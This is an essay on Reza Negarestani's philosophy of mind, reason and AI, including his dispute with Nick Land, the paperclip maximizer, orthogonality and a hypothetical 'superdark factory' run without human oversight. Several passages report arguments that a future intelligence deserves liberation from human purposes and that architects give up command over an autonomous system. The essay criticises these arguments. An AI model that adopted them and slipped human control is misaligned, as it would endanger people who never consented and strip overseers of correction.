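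Kanzi is a thought experiment, and Negarestani chose the automaton's capacities by analysing what human thinkers do, so its success cannot confirm his analysis. The thought experiment can still expose gaps in the analysis, because a reader can ask at each stage what the automaton lacks. Mackay compares the parts to Lego modules that later researchers could replace.

The example also presupposes norms, whose origin it needs to explain. Kanzi learns them from guardians and peers, but the first community of speakers had no guardians. Negarestani's best answer is in the 2014 essay, where norms exist in shared practices before anyone can state them. A group can correct its members' behaviour before it has a word for "correct". It is still hardest to explain how mere correction turned into something members could recognise as right or wrong.

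### Progress without a teacher

Norris reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Pli* in *The Education of Kanzi and the Notion of Progress*. Urbanomic quotes him calling it "dense and challenging" and well worth a patient reader's time. Negarestani connects the education and progress of Norris's title by treating Kanzi's growth as a small version of the history of intelligence. Negarestani thinks humans live in the prehistory of intelligence and have a duty to continue it.

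The comparison is flawed because Kanzi's teachers already know what maturity is and can tell whether the pupil is advancing, but nobody has that knowledge about intelligence as a whole. Negarestani appeals to Plato's idea of the Good and holds that anyone who thinks is aiming at something better, but people who share that aim can still disagree completely about what would be an improvement.

His best reply is that later thinkers judge progress by looking back. A later stage of thought counts as progress when it explains what the earlier one got right and where it went wrong. His example is gravitation, where Einstein's theory is an advance partly because it recovers Newton's as a special case. This works well in physics, where old and new theories can be tested against the same measurements. It is harder to apply to values, because a society that has abandoned an ideal may also have lost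 the ability to see what was good about it.

### Why AI is a philosophical project

In *Reengineering Philosophy*, Negarestani credits his method to Rudolf Carnap, who used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with more exact ones. A metal beam has one kind of hardness at the scale of the whole beam and another at the scale of its crystals, so an engineer asks which kind is meant. Negarestani likewise expects "mind" to cover many processes at different levels, each needing its own description, with no single explanation that covers them all. He also borrows a contrast from the Carnap scholar André Carus between "drifters", who keep dividing a concept until nothing connects the pieces, and engineers, who divide it and then try to fit the pieces back together.

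Negarestani considers AI "a philosophical field, ultimately". Turing wanted to build a mind, but many later researchers settled for programs that solve particular problems. Anyone who returns to Turing's aim has to decide what would count as success, and programming can't settle that. He mocks the test of whether a machine can make good coffee, asking why a general intelligence should care about human taste. He argues that a general intelligence, like a human being, should be able to go beyond the kinds of experience it started with.

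The case for philosophy as a source of standards is convincing, but it is less clear whether philosophers can also help to build the machine. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the book contains little about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

Negarestani also applies explication unevenly. When Mackay asked whether a real intelligence would need sexuality or some other irrational drive, Negarestani replied "Grow up!" and said that such concepts were too vague to demand of a machine. But "mind" was also vague, and he spent a book refining it. Emotion might deserve the same treatment, especially since he believes that reasoning could produce new emotions.

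### Superintelligence and the right to gamble

Negarestani denies that a system could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a trivial goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's famous "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, depends on this possibility. In a passage Moynihan quotes, Negarestani says that an artificial agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities could have "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its builders had wired it to make paperclips. Such an agent could ask for reasons, including reasons for making paperclips.

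Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Moynihan points out that Bostrom defines it as skill in choosing means to an end. A system with that skill alone would not be a general intelligence in Negarestani's sense, but it could do just as much damage. An agent that can question its goal may also still keep it. If it cares only about paperclips, it would see coming to care about something else as a failure. The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer observes that the book does not engage with arguments about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals compatible with human interests. This omission leaves Negarestani's reassurance incomplete.

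Negarestani nevertheless thinks that a future intelligence should be free to leave human purposes behind. He told Gironi that humans became what they are by gambling against a supposedly fixed nature and the judgement of their ancestors. If they think they were entitled to that gamble, they have no good justification for denying it to whatever intelligence comes after them, whether their own children or something unlike them. The 2022 summary puts this as a command, "Liberate that which liberates itself from you", and calls anything else the perpetuation of slavery.

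The argument rests on consistency, and it has force against people who would keep a reasoning machine in servitude merely because it was not born human. But the right to risk one's own future does not extend to other people's. Grown children leave home under laws that protect everyone else, and few of them could endanger the whole species, as a powerful artificial intelligence might. Most of the people exposed to that danger would have had no say in creating the machine.

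Negarestani's use of "risk" hides this difference. In the 2014 essay, he says that the risk is to commitments that people have failed to update, not to humanity as such. Moynihan similarly connects risk with the willingness to let others refute one's claims. But a person who loses an argument gives up a belief, while people who build a dangerous machine may kill others. Moynihan himself says that mistakes in thinking about AI could now have stakes as high as extinction.

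A defender could answer that caution also imposes risks. If people refuse to build a machine that could have cured diseases, those who die of them had no say either. Every generation also makes choices for the next without its consent. This is true, but it shows only that some imposed risks are unavoidable, not that this one is acceptable, especially if the harm could not be undone.

Negarestani's own theory suggests a stricter rule. Members of a space of reasons have responsibility as well as authority, so anyone who endangers others owes them a justification that they can challenge. This rule would apply to a future intelligence, and it already applies to the people who want to build one. A machine that could reason would have a strong claim to freedom. But until it exists, a decision not to build it denies nobody freedom, and the people its builders endanger are entitled to ask them to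 stop.

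## Disputes over style, universal reason and current AI

Some admirers of *Cyclonopedia* saw Negarestani's turn to reason as a betrayal. He told Gironi in 2018 that many friends and readers felt this way about his recent work, and he did not try to win them back. He said that a philosopher is "a traitor par excellence" who owes loyalty to thinking rather than to any thinker or trend.

### How much he left behind

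Urbanomic tells a smoother story in its description of Negarestani's long-delayed collection, *Abducting the Outside*. He begins with horror and decay, follows them down to the core of the earth, then loses his allegiance to the planet and its sun and arrives at rationalist inhumanism. Urbanomic is selling the collection and so has an interest in presenting his work as a single story, but it also admits that he keeps making his line of thought "unrecognizable".

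Xenogothic, a blogger who worked on the collection, looked for the connection in the books themselves. *Black Metal Science* (2019) proposes that *Cyclonopedia* tried to make the weird real, whereas *Intelligence and Spirit* makes the real weird, much as astronomers do when they spend enormous effort on a barely legible picture of a black hole. The post quotes a passage in which Negarestani calls true nihilism "the beginning of reason, not its end", because the search for truth destroys every picture of the world that claims to be complete. The mood of the early work clearly survives here, but in the treatise somebody has to give a reason for discarding these pictures, whereas in the novel oil wrecks them.

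Negarestani's later treatment of "the Outside", his early name for whatever exceeds human thought, provides better evidence. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, a talk he later published, Negarestani (2025) still holds that something always escapes any finite account. He returns to the image of a face in the sand erased by a wave, and adds that new tracings can be made in the sand. For him, contact with the unknown counts as knowledge only if people can reconstruct what happened and revise their views. In *Cyclonopedia*, by contrast, Parsani makes contact with something and disappears. Negarestani is still addressing the same problem but has reversed his answer, so readers who loved the novel because the Outside defeats reason are right that he has abandoned that position.

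Negarestani now thinks that philosophy needs a different kind of prose, but he did not give up experimental fiction altogether. *Unidentified Gliding Object*, an experimental fiction he wrote for the journal *ŠUM*, opens with the explosion of animal life 541 million years ago. Its subtitle, "The Day the Earth Was Unmoored", would suit a chapter of Parsani's notes.

### What a style can hide

His reason is that philosophers owe their readers what he calls semantic transparency. A reader should be able to tell what a sentence claims and what follows from it. Inventive, emotionally charged prose makes this harder, so conventional ideas can pass as radical ones. Gironi replied with Ray Brassier's aphorism that experimental form can mask conservative content, while conservative form may hold radical content. Negarestani's models for radical content in a conservative form are Carnap, Sellars and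 the German philosopher Lorenz Puntel, whom many readers find pedantic.

His main example of the first kind is Nick Land. He calls Land one of the greatest living writers in English and says that Land uses this gift to recruit young people who are tired, with good reason, of academic philosophy. Beneath the style he finds social Darwinism and ideas about cybernetics that have not advanced since the 1970s. In the 2025 talk he also describes Land's appearance at the 1996 Virtual Futures conference. Instead of reading a paper, Land performed from behind the stage as "DogHead SurGeri", croaking invocations over a soundtrack until the words broke down into noise. An audience that mistakes its own confusion for a sign of depth will not ask the speaker to defend his claims.

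Moynihan had found an ancestor for this in Mr Mystic, a character in Thomas Love Peacock's novel *Melincourt* (1817) who prefers darkness to the light in which others could check what he says. Negarestani adds an Iranian precedent, Ahmad Fardid, often called the Iranian Heidegger, who turned imported philosophy into a vocabulary of "Westoxification" that clerical conservatives and the post-revolutionary state could use without arguing for anything. Although Fardid hated modern technology and Land worships it, Negarestani thinks both succeeded in places where people had lost the habit of patient disagreement.

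Negarestani's own early prose is a fair test of the argument. *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020), an essay comparing his and Land's ideas of the inhuman, reproduces a 2010 passage in which decay unites "the lytic functions of chemistry and the smoothing functions of differential calculus". The chemistry is sound, since lysis means breaking down. But a smooth function in calculus is one that can be differentiated any number of times, which has nothing to do with softness, and even a steel ball has a smooth surface. The passage uses the two senses of "smooth" in place of an argument.

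In a piece on Lovecraft, excerpted by the blog Deep Cuts in *"Machines Are Digging" (2009) by Reza Negarestani*, Negarestani describes the earth rising up against the sun's "solar capitalism." Readers who know Bataille on the sun's squandered energy can reconstruct a line of thought from that phrase, but it tells other readers only that Negarestani dislikes the sun.

These passages hide missing steps, and nothing in them is especially conservative. He is right that style can conceal a weakness, but the weakness need not be political, and conservative ideas can be expressed just as well in plain prose. Land's politics can be judged only from the content of his writing.

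Negarestani still does not write plainly. In the 2025 talk, he describes Land arriving with "a jerry can full of accelerants", which looks like a reply to the preface in which Land had described Negarestani with a can of gasoline. He has a defence that Land could also use. He told Gironi that feeling should not guide philosophers while they work out an idea, but that they need it when they spread the idea, or they will end up talking only to each other.

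### Capital as a form of intelligence

Land's own view starts from Deleuze and Guattari's question of whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further and "accelerate the process". According to *Escape Velocities*, an essay in *e-flux*, Deleuze and Guattari advised caution, and Land dropped that caution. The essay quotes Land as writing, "Capitalism has no external limit, it has consumed life and biological intelligence".

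In "Teleoplexy" (2014), Land uses the title word for a process that intensifies itself by turning means into ends. Machines make money, the money buys better machines, and the loop needs no purpose beyond its own growth. Land considers this process "indistinguishable from intelligence".

The post "Against Orthogonality" applies the idea to AI. Orthogonality is the thesis, associated with Nick Bostrom, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Land objects that this makes values "transcendent in relation to intelligence" (quoted in Pollack, *Of Machines and Monkeys*), as if they stood above the mind that pursues them. He sees no such values in nature. In his view, animals acquired their drives because these helped them survive, and what people call final values are means that have outgrown their original purpose. He argues that a machine that applies its intelligence to becoming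 more intelligent will beat one that serves any other goal, so self-improvement is the only goal that lasts.

Land's position is attractive because he explains values without appealing to anything outside nature, and takes seriously the possibility that those who stop to deliberate will lose to those who don't. Vincent Le, defending Land in *Spirit in the Crypt*, argues that neorationalists are dogmatic humanists because they require every intelligence to meet human standards of meaning. On this view, superior minds will filter out human illusions better than human argument can, and "only time will tell" which ideas survive.

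Negarestani also rejects orthogonality, as his answer to the paperclip maximizer showed, but he thinks a mind can outgrow its goal by asking whether the goal is worth having. Land relies on competition to remove minds that keep goals other than becoming more intelligent, but it may not remove them. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has an excellent reason to make itself more intelligent first, because it could then make more of them. It would compete as hard as any rival to become more intelligent and still keep its original goal.

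### Winning and being right

Negarestani mostly sets that weakness aside and disputes the next step. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, he argues that even if the self-improver wins, Land needs a further argument to show that it deserved to win or that its beliefs were true.

He also draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini to distinguish the traits found among survivors from the traits that helped them survive. Hearts make a thumping sound, for example, but that trait spread only because it came with pumping blood. Anyone who says that markets select for intelligence therefore has to name the mechanism and say what would have happened without it.

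Prices can't fill the gap because price is, in Negarestani's summary, "a signal, not a reason". A price depends on who holds power, who is desperate and who knows what. If a worker accepts a low wage because there is no other employer in town, no one can tell that from the wage alone.

His best example is Land's reading of the time-travel film *Looper* in *Templexity* (2014). Land takes a line about going to China, and the cuts and terms that came with a Chinese co-production, as signs of the future acting through the market. Negarestani attributes them to a film company that wanted distribution in China. He also rejects Land's argument about Pythia, an imagined superintelligent oracle. Land reasons that if getting everything we want requires Pythia, then we really want Pythia. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he wants oxygen rather than writing.

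Land could retreat to the claim that he was only forecasting the outcome, not endorsing it. The distinction between winning and being right would then do little to refute him, since a process can win without deserving to. Negarestani responds to this case with Bogdanov, who treated selection as happening under conditions that people can partly shape. Nineteenth-century mills that employed children could undercut those that did not, until legislatures banned the practice. The ban changed which mills survived without ending competition. But a country that bans something profitable may lose business to one that permits it, so the reply works only to the extent that people can act together.

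In the talk, Negarestani repeats a fault he criticises in Land. He complains that Land treats every objection as a symptom, but he tells his listeners that when Land's defenders plead complexity, they should "treat it as a tell". He also dismisses in advance anyone who finds the talk merely bitter. A defender of Land who did have a more complex argument would get no hearing.

### A project for people who disagree

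Land is a leading writer of neoreaction, a right-wing current that rejects democracy and imagines many small states competing for residents. Negarestani's universalism is the opposite programme. He told Gironi that people already share a good deal in the abstract, since they use a public language even for private thoughts and all experience depends on some common capacities. For him, the task is to turn what people share in the abstract into actual conditions under which everyone can think and do more.

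He thinks that work has to start locally but fails if it stays local. He calls this danger "Habsburg syndrome", after the inbred dynasty. A group that consults only itself runs short of ideas because it regards most of the people it could learn from as enemies.

Critics of universalism most often object that it flattens differences. Negarestani concedes this about the older European versions, including Kant's, and calls any universal scheme that ignores local needs a disguised imperialism. He denies that reason belongs to the West, pointing out that Africans, Middle Easterners and Asians built sophisticated philosophies long before the European Enlightenment. This is a good answer to people who call philosophy a white discipline, but it leaves open who would run the shared project. He wants people to abolish their "pathological particular traits", and somebody has to decide which traits those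 are. A government could apply that phrase to a minority's religion. He later insists that people must be able to challenge and reverse decisions, but this right would protect the minority only if it had the means to use it.

Others would rather build a separate community than repair a corrupt world. Negarestani replies that they have mistaken capitalism for a total system from which nothing decent can be made, and that their commune depends on the world it claims to have left. He is right that this dependence undermines their claim to purity, but it does not make the community useless. The New Centre also relies on outside institutions, and small groups like it can test an arrangement before anyone proposes it more widely, as one would expect an engineer to do.

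Neoreactionaries say that people are too bound up in their own experience to share a universal project. Negarestani replies that the same problem would arise on their islands. Residents who agree on an ideology still differ in history and desires, and small frictions add up until the islanders, having warded off their enemies, start "eating" their kin. Leaving a large society does not get rid of politics. But if a few thousand like-minded people cannot stay united, the prospects for several billion look worse. Negarestani also replies to the fatalists whose slogan is "let it go" that people who call all political norms oppressive are still telling others what they ought not to do.

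Negarestani describes himself as a leftist who believes in the reality of class struggle, which he considers an awareness of economic facts and hardly a political position. He prefers the label "rational pessimist", meaning that he is hopeful about what is possible but has little faith in the methods now available for achieving it. He gives collective action a very slim chance at present. He supports the left accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in their attempt to build a broad consensus, but complains that left accelerationism has no plan or budget for education. He rejects giving up, because he sees no good justification for a species to survive if it will not even try to imagine and build something better.

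The 2025 talk uses a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to suggest what a better method would look like. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other, they starve, however long they wait. A rule can prevent this, for example that one philosopher must reach for the right-hand fork first. This is a neat answer to "only time will tell", although Dijkstra's philosophers all want the same thing and will obey any rule. Brassier had already cautioned Negarestani against adopting engineering wholesale as a political method. Negarestani agreed that politics has its own norms, but said that engineers do not start with an agreed purpose either, since the functions of a system change as people use it.

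### The factory that nobody understands

Ten months after mocking Land's darkness, Negarestani responded to a proposal that makes darkness a design principle. A "dark factory" can run with the lights off because nobody works in it. *The Superdark Factory* (Poliks, Alonso Trillo, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), published in the MIT Press journal *Antikythera*, describes a hypothetical company that has no people inside and also decides what to make, how and why. The aim is for the company to exceed anything its creators could have specified.

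Negarestani's response in TripleAmpersand Journal explains how this would work. The architect makes what economists call a Stackelberg move, committing first so that everyone else must respond to the conditions already in place. The architect then gives up command of the factory's interior and deals with the factory only at its boundary, through a charter that the factory can help revise. This is necessary, the response argues, because a governor who insists on understanding everything will permit only futures that people already "know how to want".

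He admires the boldness of this but rejects one inference in it. The paper argues that a full description of the factory would be of no practical use to an outside observer, that no part of the factory should therefore be able to assemble a working model of the whole, and that the factory's identity must come from outside. Negarestani replies that incomplete self-knowledge is still self-knowledge. Different parts can hold partial models that are good enough to correct what they do, and the paper already assumes something similar when it measures costs and returns by what the factory depends on and can do. For example, nobody in a large hospital understands the whole of it, but the pharmacy can still find out why it keeps running short of a drug.

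This is right but incomplete, because partial models can each work well and still leave out a danger that they create together. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks managed the risks on their own books but failed to see how those risks were connected. Negarestani says that rational agency needs "some capacity" to reopen the terms on which a system acts. He would have to say how much capacity it needs, and who notices when the partial models are all wrong together.

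A further objection uses the authors' own theory. They define the factory by its relations rather than by a fixed list of parts. If so, the architect's first boundary is only one relation among many, and what the factory later does can change what the factory is. The founding act can't be exempt from the history it starts. Negarestani does not accuse them of wanting to master the factory, since the architect does give up direct control. A subtler imbalance remains, in which the architect helped to constitute the factory.

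### What the new agents can and cannot show

In the same response, Negarestani relates the factory to his own paper *Deep Objects, Broken Metabolism*. By his account, an intelligence has agency to the extent that it can tell which of its conditions are accidents of history and which it depends on, and can then change the accidents without breaking anything it needs. People can lose this ability while keeping the formal right to decide. For example, a board of directors might still sign every decision when no one on it understands them any longer.

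He then revises *Intelligence and Spirit*. He keeps its criterion that a rational agent must be able to justify, criticise and revise its commitments in the light of reasons. But he no longer thinks the book's account of how such an agent develops should be read as the likely path of contemporary AI. Present systems can keep gaining power to act without developing the rational integration he associates with sapience.

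He does not mention that the concession weakens his reassurance about the paperclip maximizer. That reassurance covered only agents with the full range of human conceptual abilities, so it does not apply to systems that become powerful without them.

AI agents have become more capable by a different path from the one Negarestani described. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found rapid growth in the length of the tasks that leading models complete about half the time, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. Nobody raised these models the way Negarestani imagined raising Kanzi, which came to language late, whereas large language models started with text. A defender of the book could still point out that the text came from a community of speakers, so the models owe their concepts to other minds, as he said any newcomer would.

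METR's result is much less relevant to the criterion, because a system can complete a task correctly without revealing whether it would stand by its answer under questioning. A better test would present the system with one sound and one unsound objection to the same claim. An agent that answers to reasons should concede only to the sound one, and should then correct anything else it had said that depended on the claim. Passing many such tests would be evidence of rational agency. Negarestani would not accept it as proof, because he holds that no record of past behaviour determines what a speaker ought to say, a limit that also applies when people judge each other.

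In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* he is less cautious, and says that a model "projects futures it cannot want". A functionalist has to explain what wanting does that the model fails to do. If wanting means keeping an aim and finding new methods when the first ones fail, an agent that finishes a long task already does some of it. If wanting means caring whether the aim is worth having, someone has to test models for that before saying that none of them can do it.
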